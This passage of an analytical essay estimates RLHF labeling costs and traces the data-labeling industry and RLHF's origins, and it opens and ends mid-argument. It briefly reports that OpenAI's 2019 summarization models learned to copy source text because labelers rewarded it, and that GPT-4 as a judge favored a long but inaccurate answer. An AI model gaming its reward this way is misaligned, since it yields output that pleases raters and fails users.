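Unlike these percentages, a comparison with wages depends on the price of computing. If a GPU sustains 30 trillion operations per second and costs $3 an hour, one petaflop/s-day takes 800 GPU-hours and costs $2,400. At that rate, training GPT-3 would have cost about $8.7 million, and the two stages of fine-tuning about $156,000 together. At $1 an hour, the figures fall to about $2.9 million and $52,000.

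OpenAI published no labeling hours for InstructGPT. The labelers produced about 14,400 example answers and 51,000 rankings, including those OpenAI set aside to check the models. If each took 15 minutes, the total is about 16,400 hours, or $246,000 at $15 an hour. Doubling both the time and the hourly rate gives nearly $1 million. If all 40 contractors had worked full-time for a year, about 80,000 hours, their wages at $15 an hour would have been $1.2 million, still well below even the lower estimate of GPT-3's training cost.

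OpenAI's InstructGPT paper puts the cost of the labels and all the computing, including experimental runs, at "a fraction" of what the company spent to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, improving existing models in this way was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

### Could the price of labels have delayed RLHF?

The price of labels is unlikely to have delayed OpenAI much. The company could spend millions of dollars on training GPT-3, so it could have afforded $75,000 for labels, or $525,000 with the extra costs. In 2021 it agreed to pay Sama about $200,000 for labels for a toxicity filter alone. There is little reason to think 5,000 hours of careful reading would have cost much more in 2017 than in 2020.

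Money affected how many labels OpenAI bought. It usually paid for only one labeler's opinion on each comparison, and in 2020 it went without a set of example summaries. On the middle estimate, those summaries would have cost another $75,000 in wages, as much as the comparisons did, and three opinions on every comparison would have raised the 2020 wages to $225,000. The teams evidently had budgets well below what the company could afford. A larger budget might have produced better data or clearer experiments, but the models worked without it.

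A university group would have found these sums harder to raise, but it would also have needed a large language model to train. On these estimates, with labeling at $15 an hour, training GPT-3 cost at least ten times as much as InstructGPT's labels if a GPU-hour cost $1, and about 35 times as much if it cost $3.

A lab with a low wage bill may still have struggled to find enough suitable people at that wage, or to spare researchers to train them. The researchers' time spent on training was the largest single expense in the 2020 estimate.

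## The data-labeling market before and after OpenAI's purchases

OpenAI could have bought comparisons of text years before it did. By 2009 a researcher had paid strangers online about $10 to judge translations, and search companies were using contractors to rate their results. People who would read carefully and apply a lab's own standard were harder to find. The vendors that now specialize in supplying such people grew mostly after ChatGPT's release, when AI labs were ordering far more labels.

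### What was for sale, and when

| Supplier | Started | First business | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionbridge | 1996 | Translation | Sold its AI data division to Telus International at the end of 2020 |
| Appen | 1996 | Speech and language data | Bought CrowdFlower's business in 2019 |
| Elance and oDesk | 1999 and 2003 | Freelance work of many kinds | Merged in 2014 and became Upwork in 2015 |
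| Mechanical Turk | 2005 | Small tasks for anonymous workers | Closed in 2026 |
| CrowdFlower | 2007 | Crowd work with quality checks | Became Figure Eight in 2018, then part of Appen |
| Scale AI | 2016 | Human tasks ordered by software | Sold 49% of itself to Meta in 2025 |
| Surge AI | 2020 | Language data from skilled contractors | Still independent |

Of the companies that found labelers for OpenAI's comparisons, only Surge opened after the 2017 experiments.

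Amazon first used Mechanical Turk to clean up its own product data. At its height, the site connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. In 2018 Amazon tried to reposition it as a labeling tool for AI training, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. CrowdFlower added quality control to crowds like this one, using benchmark tasks about a decade before Scale automated their creation for OpenAI.

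### Language labels for $26

By 2008, researchers had good evidence that an open crowd could label language. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to redo five tasks that experts had already labeled, with ten people answering each question. They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82. Brendan O'Connor worked at Dolores Labs, the startup that became CrowdFlower.

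| Task | Labels | Cost | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 7,000 | $2.00 | 5.9 | Four workers' average matched one expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 300 | $0.20 | 0.2 | Correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.3 | 89.7% correct by majority vote |
| Decide which of two events came first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 39.9 | 94% match with the experts |
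| Choose the meaning of "president" | 1,770 | $1.76 | 8.6 | 99.4% correct by majority vote |

The figure of four workers per expert is an average over the emotion ratings. It took two workers to match an expert on anger or sadness and nine on surprise, while even ten were not enough on fear. On the sentence task, experts had agreed with one another 91% to 96% of the time, so the crowd fell slightly short of them.

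In 177 examples of the word "president," the crowd workers' vote differed from the experts' answer key only once. In a sentence beginning "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today," the key wrongly labeled him the head of a company, and the workers voted nine to one against that label.

These results applied to very short texts. A worker could read a headline in seconds, and most questions had an answer that nearly everyone would accept on reflection. The labels cost about a tenth of a cent each, roughly a thousandth of the $1.16 in wages estimated for one of OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons. Workers rated 1,724 word pairs an hour but only about 90 sentence pairs, and in 2019 OpenAI wanted 5,000 answers an hour about much longer passages.

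### Ranking translations and search results

Machine-translation researchers had already moved from scores to comparisons. At their annual contest in 2007, evaluators scored some translations on 5-point scales and ranked others from best to worst. The organizers reported chance-corrected agreement of about 0.37 for the rankings and 0.25 or lower for the scores. Later contests relied on rankings. OpenAI made a similar change in 2019, when it gave up ratings from 1 to 10.

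The translation rankings soon became a large source of preference data. In 2009 Chris Callison-Burch, one of the organizers, used Mechanical Turk to recreate expert judgments from the previous year's contest for $10, and the combined answers agreed well with the experts'. By 2013 a single contest produced hundreds of thousands of ranked pairs, partly from Mechanical Turk, though the number of separate judgments was much smaller because each ranking of five translations yields ten pairs. The organizers mainly used the results to grade translation systems, and other researchers used them to tune automatic measures of quality. These measures served roughly the same purpose as a reward model, though few people were training translation systems against them.

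Search companies were buying work even closer to what RLHF needed. Appen and Lionbridge supplied people who rated search results for relevance, sometimes by comparing two pages of results side by side. Google's public guide for its raters, released in 2015, ran to about 160 pages. So before anyone tried RLHF on a language model, there was already a market for trained readers who applied a client's detailed standard to subjective questions.

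### Twelve usable workers out of 200

An open crowd still needed a lot of filtering before it could judge summaries. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, measured how much. They admitted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, then tested 200 of them in two stages:

1. Workers studied definitions and examples, wrote the instructions out in their own words, and judged three summaries on six qualities, such as whether everything in the summary came from the article. A hidden check told them to ignore the question and choose particular answers.
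2. Those who made at most one mistake went on to rate 40 summaries for how well they captured the important points, which took about an hour.

Sixty-two workers failed the hidden check despite their nearly perfect approval records. Only 26 passed the first stage, and 12 of them finished the longer second stage. Of the other 14, half never started it and half gave up partway through. The pay may have been partly responsible, since it worked out to about $2 an hour in the first stage and $7.50 in the second.

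The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who passed. At that rate, a lab that wanted 80 labelers, as OpenAI did in 2020, would have had to test about 1,300 people and spend $3,400, a small sum compared with an estimated $75,000 in wages. Crowd workers may also have been worse in 2023 than in 2017, because many were by then using language models to do their tasks, according to a study cited by The Decoder.

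The 12 workers who passed screening agreed well with one another. The best-matched pair had a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.55, compared with at most 0.27 among three researchers who did the same task. But on a later set of summaries, the workers' answers matched expert judgments less well than Zhang and colleagues had hoped, and they concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness. A lab could cheaply find people on Mechanical Turk who agreed with each other, but it would still have had to teach them its own standard.

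### What self-driving cars paid for

According to Forbes, Scale started in May 2016 as a way for software to order small tasks from people. Self-driving car companies soon became its most important customers, because their systems had to learn from huge numbers of images in which someone had outlined every car, cyclist and pedestrian.

This work gave Scale AI three things that OpenAI later used or adapted. The first was a programming interface that let a customer's software send a question and receive the answer without human contact between the two companies. The second was a large remote workforce, much of it recruited and trained through its subsidiary Remotasks in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. The third was automated quality control. On some image projects, Scale judged labelers partly by a neural network's estimate of how accurately they had placed an object.

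That last check had no equivalent for subjective text. A box around a pedestrian has a correct position, and a network trained on enough boxes can flag one that is too far to the left. In 2019 nobody had a network that could reliably flag a poor choice of the "most descriptive" passage, and OpenAI was buying the labels to train one. Scale had to build its automatic benchmark system instead.

In August 2019, a month before OpenAI published its results, Scale raised $100 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, largely because of its work for car companies. Demand from those companies had therefore given Scale the capacity to take OpenAI's order.

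### Orders grow after ChatGPT

Meta was soon buying far more comparisons than the earlier projects had used. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared, it released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download. Meta reported collecting 1,418,091 comparisons for the models in weekly batches, about 22 times the number in OpenAI's 2020 summary dataset and nearly nine times the number in Anthropic's. If each comparison took five minutes, the labelers worked about 118,000 hours, or about what 60 full-time employees work in a year. At $15 an hour, they would have earned about $1.8 million in total.

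Meta also bought example answers and stopped at 27,540 after finding that a smaller set of good ones worked better than a large set of poor ones. It also noticed that examples from different vendors could produce markedly different models, and advised others to check what vendors sent them.

Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 with about $2 million of his own savings and took no outside investment in its early years, according to VietTimes' *Tỷ phú kín tiếng với triết lý “nuôi dạy AI”*. The company could therefore expand only about as fast as its customers paid it. It recruited lawyers, doctors and engineers, and within about a year was supplying most of the labelers for WebGPT. By 2024 its revenue had passed $1 billion, according to press reports the following summer.

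Scale took in $870 million in 2024, according to Forbes. It had hired quickly for chatbot work and ended up with too many people. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that when Scale cut staff in 2025, its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, wrote that the company had "ramped up" its generative AI capacity too fast.

Not every company with a large crowd of labelers benefited from the boom. Appen had been labeling language data since the 1990s and had more than a million registered workers, but its revenue fell from $388 million in 2022 to $273 million in 2023, according to its annual reports. Early in 2024, Google ended a contract that had brought in more than a quarter of Appen's 2023 revenue. Appen's workforce was suited to rating search results and advertisements, while most of the new money went to companies whose better-qualified workers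 did harder tasks.

### Meta takes half of Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, in a deal that valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI lab. Scale had been labeling data for Meta's competitors, and its instructions to workers could reveal what those competitors were trying to teach their models.

Within weeks, journalists reported that OpenAI and Google were ending their work with Scale. OpenAI denied that fear for its trade secrets was the reason. Another possible cause, which Jackson mentions, is that Scale had left confidential training documents for Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors.

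In November 2025 Scale's finance chief disputed that the company was losing its customers, saying it still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies," according to CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025). By then OpenAI, Google and xAI were no longer listed as customers on Scale's website. Scale had expected $2 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Mako's *מטא השקיעה בה מיליארדים*, which cites Bloomberg, but it took in just under $1 billion.

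The labs that left Scale could turn to its rivals. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, told Forbes that customers phasing out Scale were bringing his company a "huge influx of demand." There is no sign that changing suppliers delayed any lab's models, so by 2025 even the best-known vendor was replaceable.

### Language models as labelers

As the vendors grew, labs found ways to use fewer human comparisons, such as having a language model make some of them. Anthropic published the first attempt at this in December 2022, training a reward model partly on people's judgments and partly on an AI system's.

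Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of feedback directly, using the human labels that OpenAI had collected for summaries and Anthropic for its assistant. Their method for summaries had three steps:

1. They gave a large Google model a post with two summaries and asked it to explain the strengths of each.
2. They asked which summary was better and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the answers "1" and "2."
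3. They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results, because the model tended to favor one position.

The label was thus a probability, such as 60% for the first summary, where a human labeler would usually have given a single choice. The researchers then trained one small model on each kind of label and had people judge the output against that of a model without RLHF:

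| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the model without RLHF | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the model without RLHF | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

People who compared outputs from models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels had no significant preference. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. In some experiments, they also skipped the reward model and had a language model score each output from 1 to 10 during training, which worked at least as well. This method removes the wait for fresh labels that caused OpenAI so much trouble in 2019.

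The human labels in this comparison were not especially reliable, since Anthropic's workers had agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. More carefully managed labelers might have beaten the AI. The AI labeler had also been trained on instructions and answers, so it depended on the kind of work it was replacing. OpenAI had no such model in 2019.

AI labelers also rate answers differently from human labelers. Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* describes a 2023 test in which Scale's workers and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, compared answers to 327 prompts. Both ranked four chatbots in the same order, but their individual ratings correlated only loosely, at 0.60 for brainstorming, 0.40 for summaries and 0.33 for code. GPT-4 ranked answers written by trained people below those of three of the four chatbots.

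One of GPT-4's choices resembles those of the labelers who always picked the longest option. The prompt asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*. A person had answered "Fiction," while a chatbot wrote a paragraph that misidentified the heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men in love with her. GPT-4 gave the chatbot's answer the highest possible preference and praised its accuracy. Later models are much better judges, but a lab that buys all its labels from one model in effect relies on a single labeler for every question.

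### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, labs no longer need people to judge a model's output. A program can check the model's answer to a math problem against a known answer, or run the model's code against a set of tests. The result serves directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without human comparisons or a reward model. The game scores that OpenAI hid from its agents in 2017 were the same type of reward.

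In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, to reason through hard problems using automatic checks alone. For its finished model, R1, DeepSeek still used reward models based on preferences to make general conversation more helpful and less harmful, because a program can't check whether advice is kind or an essay is worth reading.

Automatic checking also creates work for people, because someone has to write the problems and make sure the checks are right, which is difficult. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 programming problems, after it examined 138 of them and found serious faults in 59.4%, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate for the full set is probably lower.

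Labs now order many of these materials from the same industry that used to sell them labels. Huxiu describes demand moving toward tasks, simulated workplaces where a model can practice, and programs that verify the outcome. Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for some records of a person using software, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. They have also become stricter buyers, and some now measure what each purchase adds to a model and blacklist vendors whose data is poor.

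### The vendors in late 2026

| Company | Started | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2016 | Just under $1 billion in 2025 |
| Snorkel AI | 2019 | More than $350 million a year, at the rate of September 2026 |
| Surge AI | 2020 | More than $1 billion in 2024 |
| Mercor | 2023 | $614 million in the first half of 2026 |

Mercor began as a recruiting tool and then switched to finding experts for AI labs. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 exceeded its total for 2025, and about 91% of it came from model developers, according to figures from The Information relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, which would be around $410 million in six months. Its customers pay about $1.50 for every dollar a worker receives, whereas Sama charged OpenAI six to nine times what its workers received in 2021.

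Snorkel sold software until September 2025, when it began selling finished data. Reuters reports in *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* that the company's annualized revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects all useful training data to involve both automation and some human input for the foreseeable future. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his customers' spending supports the prediction about human input for now. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese developers as customers.

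Scale, by contrast, shifted investment under Droege from labeling to building AI applications for companies and governments. Scale AI's *Scale's Next Era* says revenue from the applications business more than doubled in the second half of 2025. Since the company's total revenue rose by less than 15% that year, its labeling business probably grew little, if at all. In July 2026 Scale hired Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as CEO. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) described the hire as a sign that Scale no longer sees itself mainly as a data business. In early December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI labs but said it would keep investing in that work, according to Mint's *Scale AI layoffs*.

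Amazon Mechanical Turk, the oldest of the open crowdsourcing platforms, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its own *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Anthropic had found half of its select workers there about five years earlier.

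## Did the labeling market decide when RLHF became practical?

The labeling market probably did not determine when RLHF became practical. Labs could already hire careful readers in 2017, but they had no language model that made those readers' judgments useful until GPT-2 arrived in February 2019. OpenAI's researchers then needed about a year and a half to learn how to collect good labels and train on them. They depended on paid labelers throughout, but there is little sign that they had to wait for labelers to become available.

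### The argument in four premises

No published work seems to argue the market explanation at length, though pieces of it turn up in writing about other things. For example, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, cite the 2017 game experiments as a kind of feedback that "does not scale," because a person has to press a button for every judgment. The full argument needs four premises:

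1. RLHF needs many reliable judgments.
2. Before some date, no market could supply them.
3. When a market could supply them, the method became practical.
4. Researchers' advocacy changed the date little.

The number of judgments RLHF needs depends on the task. OpenAI used about 5,000 to change the tone of a story and 60,000 for each of its main summarization models. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler slightly improved a translation system with ratings of only 800 translations (*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). But a lab that wants a general assistant needs many judgments.

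The judgments also have to be reliable, up to a point. Kreutzer and Riezler had earlier helped train a system on 148,000 star ratings that users of a shopping site gave to translated product titles. It didn't work, and they suspected that the ratings were too unreliable. But Anthropic trained a useful assistant on labels that its own researchers agreed with only about 63% of the time. So the premise holds if "reliable" means that most labelers are trying and most of their errors are scattered.

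The claim that no market could supply such judgments is much weaker. Search companies were already paying people to apply long, detailed guides to subjective questions, and two of the three companies that found labelers for OpenAI in 2020 had roots in the 1990s. Before 2019, though, nobody seems to have sold checked, subjective judgments of a text within half an hour. Nobody tried ordering 60,000 summary comparisons in 2016, so a lab that did might still have run into an unforeseen problem.

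The order of events doesn't fit the third premise. OpenAI had fast labels in 2019, but the summarization models it trained on them learned to copy text from their inputs. It got good summaries the next year, after it had accepted slower labeling and begun managing the labelers itself.

Companies with more money than OpenAI, such as Google, had access to the same labor but did not use it for RLHF, so the supply of labor can't explain which labs adopted the method.

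### Labeling as a software service

A better version of the argument is that the labor already existed, but managed labeling that software could order was new in 2019. Before then, on this view, a research team that wanted labels had to hire and manage the labelers itself.

Recruiting and supervising labelers was manageable in 2017, because an experiment took at most five hours of labeling. If one person judges 24 full-length summary questions an hour, 60,000 labels take 2,500 hours, or 500 times as long. Few machine-learning researchers would want to recruit and supervise enough people for that much labeling when the experiment might fail. Whether they try it could depend on having a vendor that reduces the work to a few lines of code.

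Christiano had hoped to finish a language version of RLHF in the first half of 2018, but OpenAI took until 2019. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he attributes the delay to the team having to build a lot of infrastructure for large language models while GPT-2 was still in development. He doesn't mention a shortage of labelers, though the labeling market may also help to explain the timing.

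Later projects fit the argument less well. If RLHF had depended on programmable labeling, teams without it should have struggled. But OpenAI got much better results in 2020, when it hired a small group of labelers itself, and Anthropic built its assistant with workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

Scale's service may have helped OpenAI most by letting it learn from a failure early. With it, the team could run a large experiment on summaries in 2019, which showed that labelers and researchers had different ideas of a good summary. Spending six months recruiting labelers first would have delayed this finding.

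### Scale built the system after OpenAI ordered it

Scale AI built its automatic benchmark system, the most novel part of its service, for OpenAI's order and only then extended it to the rest of its language work. RLHF therefore led to this part of the labeling service, the reverse of the market explanation, in which the supply of labels led to RLHF.

Later customers could buy quick, checked judgments of text partly because an RLHF team had asked for them first. Scale would have had little reason to build its language labeling system that year without OpenAI's order, so the fact that the system and RLHF appeared together doesn't mean that the system made RLHF possible.

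The reversal is only partial, because Scale's programming interface and remote workforce came from its business with car companies and would have existed without OpenAI.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale after ChatGPT. The vendors' language work grew most after RLHF succeeded, so that growth can't have decided when RLHF became practical. It does show how quickly the industry expands when somebody is willing to pay, which makes it less likely that a shortage of labelers or vendors would have held up a determined buyer in 2017.

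### What the model explanation gets right

The model explanation can go through the same test. Its premises are that RLHF on language needs a model that already writes and reads well, that no such model existed before about 2019, and that RLHF followed soon after one did. The dates fit fairly well:

| Date | Language models | RLHF on language |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | Google publishes the transformer, the design behind GPT | OpenAI tries a prototype on an older design and drops it |
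| June 2018 | OpenAI publishes the first GPT | OpenAI builds up a team during the year |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | |
| September 2019 | | OpenAI publishes its GPT-2 experiments, in which the summarizers copy |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | |
| September 2020 | | OpenAI's summaries beat the human-written ones |
| January 2021 | | OpenAI releases the first InstructGPT model in beta |

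The 2017 prototype is the most informative entry. Christiano built it with Alec Radford, who later created GPT, using an LSTM, then the standard network for text. It did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had the same employer, the same method and access to the same freelance labor as later, so the main thing missing was a better language model. However, he gives no details of the test, and a quick prototype can fail for mundane reasons.

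*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence. Böhm and colleagues trained reward models on one fixed set of human ratings and changed only the component that reads the text. When that component was a network they had trained themselves, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.35 with people's ratings. With BERT, a language model Google had pretrained on a large body of text, the correlation rose to 0.51. The standard measures based on shared words had correlations of about 0.3 or less. Better pretraining therefore made the reward model match people's ratings much more closely with the same labels, although BERT did worse than the simpler components in a second design.

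Better models can explain why RLHF on language didn't work in 2017, but they don't fully explain why it took until late 2020. OpenAI's smaller summarization model of 2020 had 1.3 billion parameters, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, so a model of roughly the necessary size existed in February 2019, 19 months before that result. Size isn't the only thing that matters, though, and the 2020 models benefited from newer pretraining. During those 19 months OpenAI also changed how it chose, taught and checked its labelers, and how it prepared the model before RLHF.

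### Who kept the work going

The idea of learning from people's judgments is older than OpenAI. Lambert traces it back to TAMER, a system from the late 2000s in which people scored an agent's actions and a model learned to predict the scores, and to a similar method called COACH. But Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI systems with expensive human evaluations.

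Researchers may have avoided human feedback because they assumed it cost too much, at a time when the labor was cheap and easy to find. The labels for one Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. This explanation resembles the market explanation, except that the obstacle would have been a mistaken belief about prices, which someone could correct by running the experiment and publishing the cost.

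Individuals made several decisions that could easily have gone differently. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using synthetic feedback for the first project, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Otherwise, the 2017 paper might not have used contractors.

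Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, was even more convinced that language was the right place to try RLHF. He wanted to go beyond RLHF to debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started the larger team that did the GPT-2 experiments.

The clearest case for advocacy is that the team kept working on RLHF after those experiments. The summarization models copied text from their sources, the labelers liked the copying, and the researchers called their results mixed. A team that only wanted better summaries could reasonably have gone back to imitating human-written ones. Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team, which spent another year hiring and training labelers until the method seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to apply it to OpenAI's products, and Jan Leike took over the team when Christiano left at the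 start of 2021. The group continued through three changes of leadership or direction because its members wanted RLHF as a first step toward harder problems in AI safety.

Other people could have adopted the method, since OpenAI had released its code for a small version of GPT-2. *GPT-2 Preference Learning* describes an independent writer's attempt to use it to generate better poetry. No other large lab seems to have followed up in the next year.

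Advocacy and better models are also hard to separate. Amodei later said in a conversation with Anthropic's other founders that the whole reason for scaling up the models was that earlier ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. A colleague added that the safety team also wanted to forecast AI progress. People remember their motives selectively, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to build GPT-3. In the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter pointed out that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer and that Radford's pretraining work had nothing to do with safety. Both accounts can be true, because Amodei was talking about scaling. If he is right, the people who advocated RLHF were partly responsible for the better models.

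### Three projects with other motives

Researchers outside the safety community were working on similar methods at the same time. Their progress is the best available evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI's team.

| | Kreutzer and colleagues | Böhm and colleagues | Jaques and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Better translation without more human translations | Better news summaries | Better conversation |
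| Source of judgments | 30 university students | Crowd ratings from another team's study | Reactions of people chatting on the team's website |
| Amount | 800 translations | 2,500 summaries, five ratings each | 14,232 exchanges |
| Outcome | Modest gain on an automatic score | Higher ratings from three to five readers | No better than the starting model in rated quality |

The three got their training labels from students, an existing dataset and a website they had built, rather than buying them from a managed vendor. This suggests that they were planning for an academic budget.

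Kreutzer and colleagues asked 16 students to rate translations from 1 to 5 and another 14 to choose between pairs. The groups were about equally consistent. The researchers then trained reward models on the results and used them to improve a German-to-English system, measuring quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation:

| Source of the reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
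| None (the original system) | 27.0 |
| Reward model trained on students' choices between pairs | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on students' ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on computed scores for the same translations | 28.2 |
| Computed score for every new translation | 32.5 |

Replacing the students with a perfectly consistent computer score added only 0.1 points, so unreliable ratings weren't holding the system back. Scoring every new translation by computer added more than four points. Some of that gap comes from comparing each output with a correct translation, which no rater had supplied, but some probably comes from the small number of judgments. The reward models tended to overfit, and the researchers mixed in 90,000 automatically scored translations to prevent it.

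This is the best evidence for the market explanation in any of the three projects, because more labels would probably have helped. Böhm and colleagues had a similar problem, and left BERT's parameters unchanged partly because 2,500 summaries seemed too few to train it on. But neither team reports trying to buy more labels and failing. Both ended by recommending wider use of the approach, and Kreutzer and colleagues specifically mentioned larger scale.

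Böhm and colleagues trained their reward model with the same Bradley-Terry formula as OpenAI and used it in reinforcement learning. In a test on 20 articles, three readers gave the resulting summaries an average of 2.20 out of 3, compared with 1.75 for a system trained on word overlap. In another test, on 30 articles, five readers preferred a system that picked out whole sentences. The researchers had given this system a small bonus for choosing an article's first three sentences, and OpenAI's labelers that year also favored the start of articles.

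Jaques and colleagues thought explicit labels would not scale, so they trained chatbots on signs of enjoyment in what people typed, such as positive words, longer conversations and laughter, which they measured by counting "ha"s. Ninety Mechanical Turk workers then rated the chatbots. The trained chatbots drew more positive reactions than the model they started from, but the workers didn't rate them higher in quality.

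The researchers also trained a chatbot on users' upvotes and downvotes. It scored 13.0 over five ratings, against 15.4 for one trained on positive sentiment. They took this as support for their view of explicit labels, but the support is weak because voting was a side task that people mostly skipped, whereas someone paid to compare replies makes every comparison. The team had 90 paid workers available and used them only for testing, so its belief about labels limited it more than the market did.

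Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI adopted Jaques and colleagues' idea of penalizing a model for drifting away from its original language.

The three projects were not fully independent of the safety researchers, since both Kreutzer and Jaques cite the 2017 game paper. But Kreutzer's group had been simulating this kind of feedback for translation before that paper came out, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) continues that work. By 2019, people who only wanted better translations or summaries had most of the method. They hadn't combined a large language model with tens of thousands of purchased judgments, and it isn't clear who would have done so next.

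### Christiano's estimate and the replies

Christiano thinks his own work made little difference to the pace of AI. He guesses that from 2017 to 2020 he was among the 100 people who sped it up most, but not among the top ten, and that he accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days, which matches his estimate that he brought powerful AI forward by "a few days."

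Christiano gives two reasons. Imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF, so the loss without RLHF would have been small. As models improved, it also became increasingly certain that somebody would use RLHF anyway. His example is John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whose team he believes built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano expects he would have done RLHF or something equally good.

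His main critic in the comments objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. The critic wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's group. Few such teams existed. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Irving co-wrote the 2022 paper on Sparrow, an assistant that DeepMind trained with RLHF.

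The critic also argued that RLHF can't have been inevitable, because other labs didn't adopt it in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens the argument. But OpenAI released the first InstructGPT model within eight months of publishing GPT-3, so the delay came from other labs' lack of interest and OpenAI's choice of product.

Much of the argument was about whether ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano credited the free chat interface and the public's surprise at how good the models had become. As evidence, he said OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, was only modestly different from text-davinci-002, which didn't. The critic replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had behaved too badly to be commercially viable, and he thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others answered that Microsoft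 had probably trained it poorly, since text-davinci-002 and LaMDA also lacked RLHF but did not repeat themselves as Sydney did.

According to a commenter in this exchange who cited OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 learned to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. This method, the main alternative to RLHF, therefore also needed paid human judgments. A lab without access to labelers could have used neither method, so access to labelers can't explain why a lab would choose RLHF.

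The critic thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, and Christiano was willing to accept this as 2–5% of a total of $200–500 billion. He guessed that skipping the release would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

These estimates don't answer the question of RLHF's timing. Someone can bring a method forward by two years but powerful AI by only a few days, if the method contributes little to progress or others catch up quickly. When one reader objected that work others would have done anyway must have a neutral effect, the reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." Another reply in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explained why waiting might have been harmless. The techniques meant to build on RLHF, such as debate, needed models about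 100 times larger than expected, so having RLHF early was less useful than its developers had hoped.

Later retrospectives have added little about timing. *What just happened?* holds alignment researchers to account because they think about their impact more earnestly than comparable groups do. That justifies asking how much they changed, but doesn't measure it. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay that drew replies in October 2025, imagines a world in which nobody worried about AI safety. Companies there put off training on human preferences because the data is expensive and they can add a list of banned words later. Researchers eventually study the method, but as a way to reduce customer complaints. The essay says it is a story and not evidence, but it does show how the market and advocacy explanations can both be true, since whether labels are too expensive depends on how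 much somebody wants them.

### The last condition to arrive

Several conditions can each be necessary for a result, while only the last one to arrive fixes its date. For RLHF on language, a simple formula expresses this:

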